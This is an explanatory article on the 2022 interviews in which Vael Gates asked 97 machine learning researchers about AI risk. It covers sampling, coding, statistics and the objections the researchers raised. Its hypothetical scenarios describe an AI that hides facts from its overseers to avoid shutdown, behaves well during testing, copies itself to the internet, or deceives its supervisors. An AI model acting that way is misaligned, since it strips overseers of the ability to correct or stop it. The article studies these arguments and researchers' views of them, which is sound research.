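# Interviews with AI researchers about AI risk, and the lists of objections drawn from them

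## The arguments researchers were asked about, and what an interview can show

Since about 2019, and in larger numbers since 2022, people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have interviewed AI researchers about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe for humanity, and asked those who doubt it why. The interviewers published transcripts, counted the answers, and drew up lists of objections with replies. In the largest of these projects, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, spoke with 97 people in February and March 2022. Most had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences.

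On 24 March 2022, Gates interviewed one of these researchers, a computational neuroscientist identified in the transcripts only by a code (*Interview with cvgig*, 2022). Gates reminded the researcher of AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in deep learning in 2012, and GPT-3, a language model that could translate a little, write some code and do some math. Gates then asked whether people would eventually build a very general system, "like a CEO AI or a scientist AI", if money, talent and better hardware kept flowing in, and if so, when.

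The researcher thought it very unlikely that the methods of the day would lead to general AI. They agreed that AI abilities were growing exponentially, but said that "the beginning of any form of saturating function is an exponential". Early on, a curve that will soon flatten looks just like one that will keep climbing. They also said that existing programs broke down outside the tasks they were built for, and that nobody understood well what went on inside them. Gates asked about the scaling hypothesis, the idea that more computing power and more data would be enough. The researcher replied that, in their experience, each small advance takes a lot of work. Many steps remained, and a failure at any one of them could limit how far the whole approach would go. They thought general AI was 50 or more years away, too far off to estimate well.

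The researcher rejected a premise of the case for AI risk, that current methods will lead to general AI. But when Gates moved on to why such a system might be dangerous, the researcher mostly agreed.

### The two arguments

Gates put two arguments to the interviewees, each with a short story about the same imaginary machine. In the first story, the owner of a "CEO AI" asks it to maximize profits while trying not to run out of money, exploit people or cause side effects. But an optimizing system needs its goal in mathematical form, and nobody is very good at putting human values and intentions into that form. Gates suspected that this might get harder as systems grow more capable, because a system that searches a larger space of possible actions has more unintended ways to meet the stated goal. The interviewee then heard the alignment problem argument, which holds that "highly intelligent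 systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to" and that this failure is dangerous.

The second story adds a safeguard: people must approve the CEO AI's big plans, and they want a one-page memo on each. The AI can't fit everything on one page, so it must leave things out. Some facts would lead people to shut it off before it made the profit, so it omits them. Gates pointed out that nobody in this story has built a wish for survival into the AI. Avoiding shutdown is useful for making a profit, as it would be for almost any other goal, which is why people in the field call such a motive instrumental. The instrumental incentives argument is that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to act so that they "are not shut off or limited in pursuing their goals", and that this is dangerous.

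The two arguments depend on each other more than the separate questions suggest, so rejecting either one outright also weakens the other. If a badly specified goal were the only problem, people could watch the machine, switch it off when it went wrong and try again. The second argument gives a reason to doubt this, since the machine that most needs correcting would have a motive to hide the evidence. A machine that resists shutdown, in turn, is much less of a worry if its goal is exactly what people wanted.

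The neuroscientist replied to the first argument, "Oh, I completely agree," but explained the problem differently. They doubted that a society, or even one company, could ever settle what the goal should be, and they mentioned the corporations and governments that already abuse people. This problem of whose values count would remain even if engineers could transfer any chosen goal perfectly. Gates replied that aligning an AI with one person is a separate question from aligning it with a multitude, and that the first may be hard enough. The neuroscientist objected to the second argument that it was "pretty ridiculous" to give a robot CEO the goal of profit instead of people's happiness. But they conceded that simple goals produce pathological results in large, complex systems, and compared the memo story to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

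### Terms the interviews depend on

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI about as capable as people across nearly all work. In the 2022 interviews, the term referred loosely to advanced AI. Gates described a system with the cognitive capacity to replace every current job, whether or not society chose to use it that way. This left interviewees room to picture different systems. The neuroscientist did not want to see a CEO AI but would have been happy with a general AI "not all that different from an ordinary person". A person's timeline, or estimate of when AGI will arrive, depends on which kind of system they have in mind.

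Existential risk covers human extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, published by the research group AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, an anonymous alignment researcher at a major AI company estimates a 25 percent chance that AI causes extinction by 2100. The researcher puts the chance that AI permanently disempowers humanity by then at 85 percent. An interviewer who asked only about extinction would have recorded a much lower estimate of the risk.

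Both of Gates's arguments concern misalignment, in which a system pursues the wrong goal. Many interviewees thought first of misuse, which is harm from people who use AI for bad ends. The neuroscientist, asked about risks in general, named government surveillance and military targeting before Gates had mentioned either argument. A person can worry about both misalignment and misuse, as the machine learning researcher David Duvenaud did in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022). He feared that machines might make themselves more powerful in some runaway event. He also feared a permanent dictatorship like North Korea's, which he thought was possible without AI and easier with it, and he wondered why people in AI safety did not talk more about runaway governments. Concern about misuse counts as an objection to the alignment case only when someone presents misuse as the more important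 problem.

In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks a fixed set of core questions and is free to follow up on the answers. Gates asked about the two arguments in nearly the same words each time but also let the neuroscientist spend several minutes on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate the units of a neural network. A tag, which social scientists call a code, is a short label that an analyst attaches to a passage of a transcript to count similar answers. Tags make 97 conversations comparable but can leave out what a speaker emphasized. An analyst could fairly tag the neuroscientist's "I completely agree" as acceptance of the alignment problem argument, and the count would then include a person whose main point was about politics.

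### Who asked, and why

Most of the interviewers already thought the risk was serious. When the neuroscientist asked at the end what the interview was for, Gates mentioned being part of the AI alignment community, though not doing direct technical work, and wanting to know what AI researchers thought of the safety arguments. A notice from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation for one of Gates's talks, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*, gives a more academic reason, which is that society doesn't understand how AI developers see the benefits and risks of their own work.

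The other purpose was field-building, or drawing more people into work on AI safety. Gates (2022) released the first 11 conversations as *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* and recommended them to anyone planning outreach to AI researchers. Gates compared the interviewer's task to therapy, "which is also about changing beliefs and behaviors", and suggested that a friendly manner and some standing in the field make people more open, apart from the strength of the arguments. Gates also warned young activists against treating established researchers as an easily influenced crowd. Gates (2022) recommended the first 23 minutes of a talk given that June as an introduction to the arguments for newcomers. The team later built the *AI Risk Discussions website*, posted 83 transcripts there, and hoped people would forward the site to technical researchers.

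This background has a drawback, since an interviewee may soften a disagreement with a friendly person who plainly cares about the subject. It also explains why Gates did the interviews and was so patient in them. One reader of the first transcripts asked Gates for a list of the arguments AI researchers give for being less worried, with counterarguments and replies to them, and Gates confirmed that this was coming.

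Individuals had tried something similar earlier. The computer scientist Michael Littman has answered such questions at least three times. In *Q&A with Michael Littman on risks from AI*, from his years at Rutgers University, he doubted that introspection could "turbocharge" intelligence, because becoming more intelligent involves experimenting with the world. The blogger jefftk (2017), in *Conversation with Michael Littman*, wanted a better sense of why Littman saw no value in work on long-term AI risk, and learned that he expected AGI eventually but very far off. Gates interviewed him in turn, and Littman and Duvenaud both allowed Gates to publish their transcripts under their names. The larger efforts came in this order:

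- August 2019: researchers at AI Impacts spoke with Adam Gleave, a doctoral student in AI safety at Berkeley, and released the transcript that December as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019).
- February and March 2022: Gates interviewed the 97 researchers.
- May 2022: Gates released the first 11 transcripts.
- July 2022: a study appeared of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, who doubt the case for AI risk.
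- By early February 2023: Lukas Trötzmüller and colleagues had put online an interactive guide to the arguments, which they announced in *AI Safety Arguments* (2023).
- May 2024: *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reported 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts about what their own field agrees on.

### Range, prevalence and cruxes

Interviews are good for finding out which objections exist. Many opinions about AI safety are never published and are found instead, according to *Big Picture AI Safety*, "in lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces", so someone who works from published texts misses them. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* pairs each argument with selected counterarguments and names people who have discussed it favorably, which is useful for seeing what the public debate contains. One argument is that events could move too fast for people to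 make real choices, and the counterargument is that AI may speed up human participation too. A list like this cannot show whether anyone in a typical laboratory has thought of either point.

Whether interviews can show how common an objection is among researchers depends almost entirely on how the interviewees were chosen. According to *AI Safety Arguments*, Trötzmüller picked his 22 effective altruists because they were skeptical. His interviews can show what skeptics in that movement think, but percentages from them can't be applied to the movement as a whole. Gates's first 11 transcripts came from six authors from the two conferences and five people Gates had chosen as especially useful to talk to. By Gates's account, those five had thought about alignment an unusual amount, while the arguments from the larger group were generally less developed. Gates would not call even the six conference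 authors fully representative.

The full set is more representative. Gates drew 92 of the 97 researchers at random from the 2021 submissions to the two conferences, according to *Interviews*, the project's index page. Suppose that one researcher in twenty holds some objection, and that everyone who holds it mentions it. The chance that it comes up at least once in 92 random interviews is 1 − 0.95⁹², or about 99 percent, compared with about 43 percent in 11 random interviews. A sample of 92 should therefore catch nearly every objection that is at least that common. It is much less precise as a measure of how common an objection is. For a view that half of researchers hold, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about ten percentage points either way.

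Both assumptions in that calculation are generous. Gates chose whom to invite at random, but people who think the subject is silly may have been less likely to answer. In a semi-structured interview, people mention what the conversation happens to bring up. A researcher who never says that engineers will test AI systems before release may firmly believe it but have spent the interview talking about chips. The counts from the 2022 interviews are best read as showing how often an objection came up, which is probably a lower bound on how many interviewees held it.

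A correct count of objections still wouldn't show how much the conclusion depends on each one. A crux is a belief that would change a person's conclusion if it changed, and many stated objections are not cruxes. The neuroscientist objected to the profit goal, for example, but granted within a few sentences that better-chosen goals could go wrong too, so dropping the objection would not have changed their view of the danger. To find a crux, an interviewer has to ask what would make a difference. Gates did this by asking what would cause the researcher to work on preventing long-term risks from AI.

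The researcher answered that they would have to be convinced that the field was heading towards existential risk "in the next few years", see "huge evidence" that general AI was near, or feel that their own work was contributing to the problem. These conditions had little to do with either argument. The researcher's conclusion depended on their doubt about current methods, which had sounded like a technical remark about saturating curves. They had also admitted that scaling was not the kind of work they wanted to do, "which is maybe biasing my response", and this suggests that stated reasons may be incomplete. Gates replied that the danger would probably not come in the next couple of years and mentioned an estimate of 2060. The researcher agreed that people who understand these algorithms have some duty to stand up to such problems if they arise, but said that for now they had their own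 interests and priorities, and this was "something to get to eventually".

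## How 97 machine learning researchers were interviewed and their answers coded in 2022

Gates ran two studies in early 2022 and later combined them into one set of 97 interviews. The larger, an academic study overseen by an ethics board, covered 86 authors from the two machine learning conferences. The smaller was the 11 interviews that Gates published first. In both, Gates wrote to researchers without an introduction, paid those who agreed, and interviewed each over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes. Gates held the 86 academic interviews between 2 February and 4 March, almost three a day. At least one of the other 11, with the computational neuroscientist, took place later in March.

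### Finding people to interview

Gates's email looked like an ordinary academic request, with a topic, a payment and a length of time. It introduced Gates as a Stanford postdoc studying how "productive and active AI researchers" see AI and the future of the field, and gave two sample questions, one about the largest benefits and risks of AI and one about what the reader would like their colleagues to believe. Gates later recalled in an online comment that the email did not mention AI safety. In a talk at Stanford, *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, Gates (2022) said it left out the risks of advanced AI to avoid biasing the sample. If it had mentioned them, people who already worried about the subject would probably have answered more often, and people who thought it was silly would have deleted the message.

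Gates remembered that usually fewer than 5 percent of people replied, which would mean more than 1,800 emails for 92 interviews. Gates said this favored "friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk about their work", along with people who wanted to help or wanted the money, and who had the time. This self-selection matters less than it would in a survey that announced its subject, because nobody could accept or refuse based on their views about catastrophe. It may still have affected the answers, since a sociable person who wants to help is probably quicker than most to grant an interviewer's point. Gates offered more money for the 11 separate interviews and doubted that the five hand-picked researchers would have agreed without it.

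In the talk, Gates first described the sample as researchers whose papers the conferences had accepted, but later, in answer to a question, as researchers who had submitted papers. *Interviews* also refers to "submissions". The difference matters a little because the two conferences reject most submissions, so a sample of submitters would include more beginners.

The timing also affected the answers. Gates finished the academic interviews before April and May 2022, when companies released several striking systems, including PaLM, a large language model, and Gato, a single DeepMind network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Some researchers who told Gates in February that progress was too slow might have answered differently in June. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, and interviewees brought up the war. Gates thought it had influenced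 those who ranked other large dangers, such as nuclear weapons, above AI.

### The people in the sample

Of the 97 interviewees, 87 were men, 8 were women and 2 were in neither group. Maheen Shermohammed, who did the statistical analysis, and Gates estimated a median age of 30 from the year each person finished an undergraduate degree. There were 38 PhD students, 8 postdocs and 10 assistant professors, but only 2 associate professors and 3 full professors. Sixty-six people, or 68 percent, worked only in academia, 21 worked only in industry, 7 did both, and 3 were at research institutes. About half of those with a job in industry worked for companies with more than 50,000 employees.

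The h-index, a common measure of a researcher's standing, is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each. After Shermohammed and Gates excluded one person, who was not mainly an AI researcher and had an h-index above 200, the median in the sample was 8, the mean was 14.5 and the highest was 87. So a few interviewees were very widely cited, and most were near the start of their careers.

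Fifty-seven of the 97 worked in the United States, 9 in Canada, 7 in the United Kingdom and 4 in China. Only 27 had studied in the United States as undergraduates, compared with 11 in China and 11 in India. The interviews therefore cover Chinese researchers largely through people who had left China. When a listener asked after the talk whether the sample was too Eurocentric, Gates said it was not representative of the world but was about what one would expect given who works in the field.

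That seems fair for people who write conference papers. But this kind of sample leaves out engineers who build large systems without publishing and executives who decide what a company builds, and it includes few senior professors. Few of the interviewees had studied AI risk. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment, and three were already doing alignment research. Gates said that very few interviewees knew the two arguments in detail, and that most had not thought about the world 50 years ahead. Many of the recorded objections are therefore first reactions, given within a minute or two of hearing the argument.

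### The script

Gates began by asking what area of AI the person worked on. In the earliest interviews Gates also asked what motivated them, but soon dropped this question. Gates then asked what they were most excited and most worried about in AI, and then what the world would look like in 50 or more years. After that, Gates asked when AGI would arrive and presented the alignment problem argument and the instrumental incentives argument. If there was time, Gates later asked about policy, colleagues, the public and the interviewee's own plans.

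Interviewees named their worries about AI before hearing any of Gates's, so those answers show what was already on their minds. The answers about AGI are less independent, because Gates introduced that question with the short speech about recent progress that the neuroscientist heard. Gates added that the field might hit a limit and need a new approach, but researchers who heard this introduction were probably still more likely to say that AGI would come than if Gates had asked the question alone.

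Unlike a survey interviewer, Gates also argued back, wanting a dialogue, and described several of these replies in the talk. When interviewees said that machines could never be as creative as people, Gates pointed out that evolution had produced people and that engineers often work more efficiently than evolution. When they said that people could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates suggested that it might foresee this and copy itself to the internet. When they wanted to discuss consciousness, Gates steered them away, reasoning that an AI could be dangerous without it.

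Interviewees explain an objection better when they have to defend it, so this method suits a study of reasons. It is less suited to counting how many people hold each view, because a person may concede a point out of politeness or tiredness. There is some evidence that interviewees' answers shifted during the conversations. Thirty interviewees said at some point that AGI would never happen, and nine of them also estimated when it would. Gates and Shermohammed checked four of the nine, and in each case the denial had come first.

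The number of people with an answer fell sharply after the core questions:

| Subject of the question | Interviewees with an answer, of 97 | What affected whether Gates asked |
|---|---|---|
| Biggest risks of AI | 95 | Asked nearly everyone |
| The world in 50 or more years | 95 | Asked nearly everyone |
| When AGI will arrive | 96 | Asked nearly everyone |
| Alignment problem argument | 95 | Asked nearly everyone |
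| Instrumental incentives argument | 91 | Some conversations ran out of time |
| Whether the interview changed their mind | 58 | Skipped with people who seemed unmoved; asked explicitly only in later interviews |
| Whether they would work on alignment | 55 | Often skipped with skeptics; asked more in later interviews |
| What colleagues should believe | 41 | Time left and the interviewee's interest |
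| AI policy | 28 | Time left and the interviewee's interest |

### Which skeptics got the later questions

Gates tended not to ask people about working on alignment research if they believed AGI would never happen or had rejected the arguments, because the question would have frustrated them. An answer to that question is missing for a third of the 55 people who at some point called the alignment problem argument valid, and for 68 percent of the 40 who responded to the argument but never called it valid. For the instrumental incentives argument, the corresponding figures are 25 percent and 78 percent.

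This makes it hard to say who was interested in the work. Among all interviewees, 16 percent of those who called the alignment problem argument valid were interested, compared with 10 percent of those who did not. Among only those with an answer, the figures are 24 percent and 31 percent. The second comparison depends on very few people, since only about 13 of the doubters had an answer and four of them were interested. The order would reverse like this if Gates had mostly asked doubters who seemed open to the work. Over the whole study, 13 people expressed interest, which is 24 percent of those with an answer and 13 percent of all interviewees. If Gates had asked everyone, the share would probably have been somewhere in between.

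Gates similarly avoided the question about changing one's mind with people who seemed very unlikely to have done so, especially if they were frustrated. Of the 58 people with an answer, 24 (41 percent) said yes, 12 were ambiguous and 22 said no. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates calls the 41 percent inflated because of this selective asking. Of all 97 interviewees, 25 percent said yes.

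Not pressing irritated volunteers was considerate and may have kept some of them talking. But about 27 of the 40 people who never accepted the alignment problem argument gave no answer to the question about working on alignment. That question often led to what would motivate a person to do such work, and no other question in the script came as close to asking for a crux.

### From transcripts to tags

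Helpers cleaned up the transcripts, and Zi Cheng (Sam) Huang then did most of the tagging in MAXQDA, a program for marking passages of text and counting the marks. Gates assisted and made occasional corrections. They made up short tags for the themes they noticed instead of using an established list of categories. One tag, for example, marked the view that misuse is a bigger problem. Shermohammed then counted the tags and compared them with facts about each interviewee, such as field, age and employer.

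Gates and Shermohammed name two main weaknesses in their data. Not everyone got every question, and they call the tagging "somewhat haphazard". When Huang and Gates tagged an answer, they could see who had given it and what else that person had said. A tagger who has just read someone's scornful remarks about AGI may take a vague answer on alignment as a rejection, but take the same words from a worried person as agreement. Gates did not check all of Huang's tags. Social scientists usually have two people tag the same transcripts separately and then publish how often they agree. Without such a figure, nobody knows how many of these tags a second reader would have chosen.

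Some tags also combined answers that were not much alike. One common reason for rejecting the alignment problem argument was that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, but Gates and Shermohammed warn that this tag was "very heterogeneous". Tagging rules also produced some results. Huang and Gates regarded AI alignment as part of AI safety, so they almost never recorded someone as knowing about alignment but not safety. Gates sets aside the resulting correlation between knowledge of the two as predetermined.

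Readers can check much of this against the transcripts, 83 of which are public. Gates had originally said that the 86 academic transcripts would stay private, but in July 2022 asked those interviewees whether they would allow anonymized versions to be published. The same message asked whether the interview had affected them. Eighty-two replied and 72 agreed. Gates announced these 72 transcripts and the 11 earlier ones along with the website. The site also has a list of tags with sample quotations, and Gates and Shermohammed invite anyone who wants to tag the material more systematically to do so.

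### Counting people who said both yes and no

The tags record what a person said at any point in the conversation, so one person can have tags for opposite answers. This has a large effect on the main results. Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment problem argument, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 people said both.

The share of researchers who accept the argument then depends on how supporters are counted. If a supporter is anyone who ever called the argument valid, there are 55, or 58 percent. If a supporter is someone who never called it invalid, there are 95 − 58 = 37, or 39 percent. Even 37 may be too high, because some of them may have given only uncertain or unusual answers. Since 55 of the 95 called the argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, one could truthfully write either that most of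 the researchers agreed with it or that most rejected it.

The results for the instrumental incentives argument were similar. Of the 91 people who responded, 55 at some point called the argument valid and 51 called it invalid, so at least 15 must have done both (55 + 51 − 91 = 15). Support is 60 percent if everyone who ever said "valid" is counted, and 44 percent (40 of 91) if those who also said "invalid" are excluded. Gates and Shermohammed reasonably describe the interviewees as "pretty split" on both arguments, but when they compared groups of researchers, they counted anyone who had ever said "valid" as agreeing.

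Someone could reasonably give both answers, because each argument combines a prediction about how AI systems will behave with a claim that this behavior is dangerous, and a person can accept the prediction but not the danger. When Gates put the instrumental incentives argument to the audience at the Stanford talk, one listener typed, "Yes, on the incentive, unsure of the danger." A tagger could reasonably mark that answer as valid, invalid or both. Other interviewees may have changed their minds as Gates argued with them. The counts do not separate people who were persuaded from people who thought of a problem after first agreeing.

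The tags also don't record how strongly people spoke. In the talk, Gates said that the researchers had been much less agreeable about instrumental incentives than about the alignment problem. The final counts show no such gap, and if anything slightly more people rejected the alignment problem argument. Gates gave the talk before finishing the analysis, so the full data may have corrected an early impression. Or people may have resisted the instrumental incentives argument more firmly.

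To get a steadier measure, Gates and Shermohammed also counted the people who had called both arguments valid. Of the 68 interviewees in academia who had responded to both arguments, 44 percent called both valid. This count still uses the generous rule for each argument, so it can include people who also raised serious objections to both.

### Sorting researchers by field

To find out whether some kinds of researchers were more skeptical than others, Gates and Shermohammed labeled interviewees by field in two ways. They based one set of labels on how interviewees described their work at the start of the conversation, and the other on interviewees' websites and the interests listed on their Google Scholar pages. They report that the two sets do not match closely.

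The choice of method can reverse a result. Deep learning researchers were among the most skeptical when grouped by their own descriptions, with 55 percent never accepting the alignment problem argument. The figure was 35 percent when they were grouped by online profiles, which made deep learning one of the more sympathetic fields. The first group had only about ten people and the second had 26. Computer vision researchers were skeptical under either method, with 62 percent and 57 percent never accepting the argument, so that result is easier to believe.

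To choose between the methods, Gates and Shermohammed checked whether fields that often rejected one argument also often rejected the other. They reasoned that responses to the two arguments measure roughly the same attitude, so the better labels should produce a closer match. The correlation was 0.43 with the interviewees' own descriptions and 0.55 with the online profiles, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They counted this in favor of the profiles, which they also thought were more accurate because the information was more regular and the tagger had more experience by then.

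The second reason is better than the first. Each correlation compares only about a dozen fields, some with fewer than ten people, and a difference between 0.43 and 0.55 could easily be chance. Neither correlation is statistically significant by the usual test. The check also assumes that people respond similarly to the two arguments, and one might have hoped to learn from the interviews whether they do. Gates calls the analyses by field "chaotic" and says they should not be trusted, but still planned to approach more people in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error, because researchers there had seemed more sympathetic.

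The other comparisons call for similar caution. Shermohammed and Gates looked for correlations between the interviewees' backgrounds and their answers, testing at least 366 pairs, judging by the row numbers in their results. If none of the pairs were related, about 18 would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. When the interviewees' fields were taken from their own descriptions, 17 passed, and when they were taken from online profiles, about 25 did. Gates and Shermohammed warn that it would not be fair to call these results significant. Gates nevertheless singled out the finding that people at higher-ranked universities more often accepted both arguments. The probability of a correlation that strong between two unrelated things is about 0.002, but among 366 independent pairs, at least one that strong would appear by chance about half the time.

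## What the 97 researchers objected to

The objections are the most useful result of the 2022 interviews, because a reason for doubt is worth knowing whether ten or thirty people gave it. In the Stanford talk, Gates (2022) went through them question by question, paraphrasing the 86 conference authors in the larger study and recalling some of the replies. Shermohammed and Gates later counted the tags for all 97 researchers.

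### Whether AGI will come, and when

Seventy-three of the researchers said at some point that AGI would come, and 30 said that it never would. Nine people said both, so 21 said only that it would never come. The dates people gave for AGI differed by centuries, and many people gave more than one. For some comparisons, Shermohammed and Gates therefore used one answer per person, which was "a very wide range" if the person had ever given one and otherwise the soonest date they had mentioned.

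| When AGI will come | People who gave this answer at some point | People after the reduction to one answer each |
|---|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 23 | 19 |
| In 50 to 200 years | 29 | 24 |
| In more than 200 years | 13 | 9 |
| Somewhere in a very wide range | 20 | 20 |
| Never | 30 | 21 |
| No date given | not counted | 4 |

Only 23 of the 97 researchers, about a quarter, named a date for AGI within 50 years. Someone who expects AGI in 150 years can accept both of Gates's arguments and still see no reason to act on them yet, so a long timeline is an objection only to the urgency of the problem.

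The people who said "never" most often explained that they couldn't see AGI coming from current progress. Some thought the field was moving too slowly, others that nothing it had built was heading towards general intelligence. The computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig*, who put AGI more than 50 years away without ruling it out, gave a version of this reasoning. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a recognition program give a bizarre answer where a person would notice nothing wrong, which made the researcher worry that such systems "are not really doing what we think they're doing". The researcher also blamed the field's incentives. Companies earn money from small gains over their rivals, and most conference papers report only that a new method beats the old ones, so few people build the understanding the field will need when its methods stop improving, which the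 researcher thought could happen within about ten years. The researcher remarked, about public figures who expect more computing power to be enough, that people who put a lot of money into a system and see results will naturally be pleased with it.

Other researchers said that AGI would need a new paradigm, a full understanding of the brain, or a body, perhaps a robot that grew up like a person. These conditions are reasons to expect AGI later more than reasons to think it will never arrive, and Gates's question had already allowed for a change of approach. Others thought that something about human biology or creativity was special, or found it strange that people could make anything smarter than themselves. These are reasons to think AGI will never arrive, and no amount of progress on particular tasks would answer them.

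A few said that people would see the danger on the way to AGI and stop. This was the only reason that involved conceding that AGI would be dangerous. Gates doubted that people are good at stopping something with so much money and power behind it.

Shermohammed and Gates had the impression that a firm "never" often reflected a different view of the world, while people who had not thought about AGI were more willing to revise their estimates. Of the nine people who said both "never" and a date, four settled on more than 200 years, three on 50 to 200, and two on less than 50.

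### Objections to the alignment problem argument

Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment problem argument, 58 called it invalid at some point. Shermohammed and Gates list five common reasons, beginning with the view that researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI. This tag covered very different answers. Many interviewees seemed to believe that other people were handling the problem, and that companies, governments or society at large already had safeguards or would have them in time. For Gates, the view "remains a point of confusion". Gates thought people might just get better and better at aligning AI, but did not expect this to happen by itself, given who is building the systems and what their goals are. But 11 of the 28 interviewees who talked about AI policy said that policymakers don't know enough.

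The next objection is that humans have alignment problems too. People already live among other people, companies and governments whose goals differ from theirs, and they manage. On this reasoning, a misaligned AI would be one more such actor and could do no more harm than people already do to each other. Gates answered that most people have far less power than a very advanced AI would. People also share a biology and much of their culture, so an AI's values could be much further from ours than any person's are. Gates added that people design AI systems and so have a chance to get the systems' goals right, which they don't have with each other. Whether the objection holds depends mostly on the first reply, since human behavior indicates the worst possible harm only for systems about as powerful as humans.

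Some researchers expected testing to take care of the problem, because engineers would try a system before releasing it, notice when it did the wrong thing, and add safeguards. Others said that designers would not choose an objective that led to such trouble. An objective function is the mathematical quantity that a system tries to maximize or minimize, and these researchers thought that people would have learned to write a good one by the time anyone built a CEO AI. The neuroscientist, who doubted that people would ever agree on the goal, disagreed. They said of the goal that "you have to have articulated it well and clearly", however good the optimizer is.

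Gates told the Stanford audience that the question about instrumental incentives was meant to address both objections, since an AI with a motive to avoid correction may behave well during testing. Researchers raised both objections again in their answers.

The last of the five reasons is that perfect alignment isn't needed. Gates had asked whether systems would fail to do "exactly" what their designers intended and whether this was dangerous, so someone could easily agree that a system will miss its target slightly but deny that a slight miss matters. Nearly every tool falls short of what its designer had in mind. The disagreement is about how much error in a very powerful system would cause a catastrophe, and neither the question nor the objection specifies an amount.

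Shermohammed and Gates thought that many objections to this argument came from a feeling that the worst case is not very bad or not very likely, and others from the uncertainty of the future. Of the 55 people who called the argument valid at some point, 30 had never heard of AI alignment.

### Objections to the instrumental incentives argument

Fifty-one of the 91 people who responded to the second argument called it invalid at some point. One of the two most common reasons they gave was that an AI would try to stay switched on only if its loss function (the measure of error it learns to reduce) rewarded this, and that no sensible designer would write such a function.

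The tag for this objection, that people won't design the loss function this way, fits two different claims, and the reply depends on which one the researcher meant. If the claim is only that nobody will program in a wish to survive, it misses the argument, since Gates's story had no such wish in it. The researcher may instead mean that designers could limit a system's goals or make it indifferent to being switched off. That is a proposed solution, and the remaining question is whether it would work.

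The other common reason was that people would watch the system and step in, or set other AI systems to check it. Gates was enthusiastic about good oversight but thought it was harder than just putting a person in charge of an AI's decisions, because an AI that reasons better than its supervisor could deceive them. Some researchers said that people could physically stop a dangerous machine. Others proposed never telling the AI that anyone could shut it down. Gates replied that a system able to act in the world would find this out for itself, just as it would find out that people die. Some researchers rejected the argument because they thought an AI would never become conscious.

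Gates found one objection quite persuasive. Several researchers said that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Gates noted that someone worried about alignment in the 1950s could hardly have made much progress without knowing about deep learning. Gates thought it would make sense to wait if AGI were 300 years and several paradigms away, and disagreed only because it might come in 10, 20 or 40 years. So for these researchers, too, much of the dispute was about timelines, although it had started with incentives. Gates also agreed that no system in mid-2022 behaved as the argument describes, and attributed this to the systems' poor reasoning.

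People who accepted one of the two arguments often rejected the other. Among those who gave a very wide range of dates for AGI, 58 percent called the alignment problem argument valid at some point and 63 percent called the instrumental incentives argument valid at some point, but only 33 percent called both valid. These figures are rough because they come from fewer than 20 people. Still, 33 percent is close to the roughly 37 percent (0.58 × 0.63) expected if people's views of the two arguments were unrelated.

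### Misuse and other dangers

Some researchers accepted that misaligned AI could be dangerous but thought something else deserved more attention. Huang and Gates tagged 29 people as making broader remarks of this kind about the two arguments. Seventeen said misuse was the bigger problem, 11 said AGI was less dangerous than other large risks, and seven said nobody could work on safety without knowing what type of AGI people would build. Some made more than one of these points.

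The neuroscientist held these opinions while fully agreeing about alignment. Asked what might cause society to collapse within 50 years, they said "climate change, pandemic or nuclear war" were much more likely causes than AI. They expected technology to be radically different by then but life to be "the same news with a different veneer", because AI would not alter "whether people are kind or cruel to one another". They agreed that the goals of a CEO AI would go wrong, then said that such a system would have to "either be a person, in order to give people what they want", or have complete control over people, in which case they thought it would really be a tool of whoever was doing the controlling. They therefore saw the danger as coming from the system's owners, even though the argument that led them there was about misalignment.

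Ranking misuse first doesn't contradict either of Gates's arguments, and 17 people is too few to show that researchers in general rank it first. But someone who worries more about what governments and companies will do with AI than about AI itself has good reason to work on surveillance or weapons policy rather than on alignment.

Gates asked 41 people what they would like their colleagues to believe. Eighteen wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety, and 13 wanted them to have better opinions about AGI. Another 13 tags were for the complaint that AI is overhyped, and ten people would have changed nothing. So many of these researchers were worried about where their field was going, though at least some would not have called it a worry about AGI.

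### Why most declined to work on alignment

Gates asked the researchers in various ways whether they would work on alignment research, and 55 gave some answer. Shermohammed and Gates could classify 51 of the answers. Three people already did alignment research, 13 were potentially interested, and 35 said no or described nearer-term safety work that they had mistaken for it. The three who already did it were all academics who expected AGI within 50 years and had called both arguments valid.

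The people who said no mostly gave reasons that had little to do with either argument. They felt that the problem wasn't theirs to address because they had other priorities, interests, skills or positions. Some thought they were too far from the front of AI research to be useful. Others said they would first need to see examples of alignment failures or instrumental incentives in existing systems. Evidence about AI could remove only this last reason. Almost all of the 13 who were potentially interested also had conditions. They wanted to learn more about the problem, or to have a specific research question or some incentive to work on it.

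In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates (2022) concluded that interviewees had probably interpreted the question differently than intended. They seemed to consider whether their jobs gave them the freedom to take on a project close to their current research that fitted their own idea of alignment, which some took to mean ethics. Gates had expected the answers to show how sympathetic people were to the arguments, but decided they didn't. Gates therefore advised offering researchers concrete projects related to their current work, because few will abandon their research for a philosophical argument.

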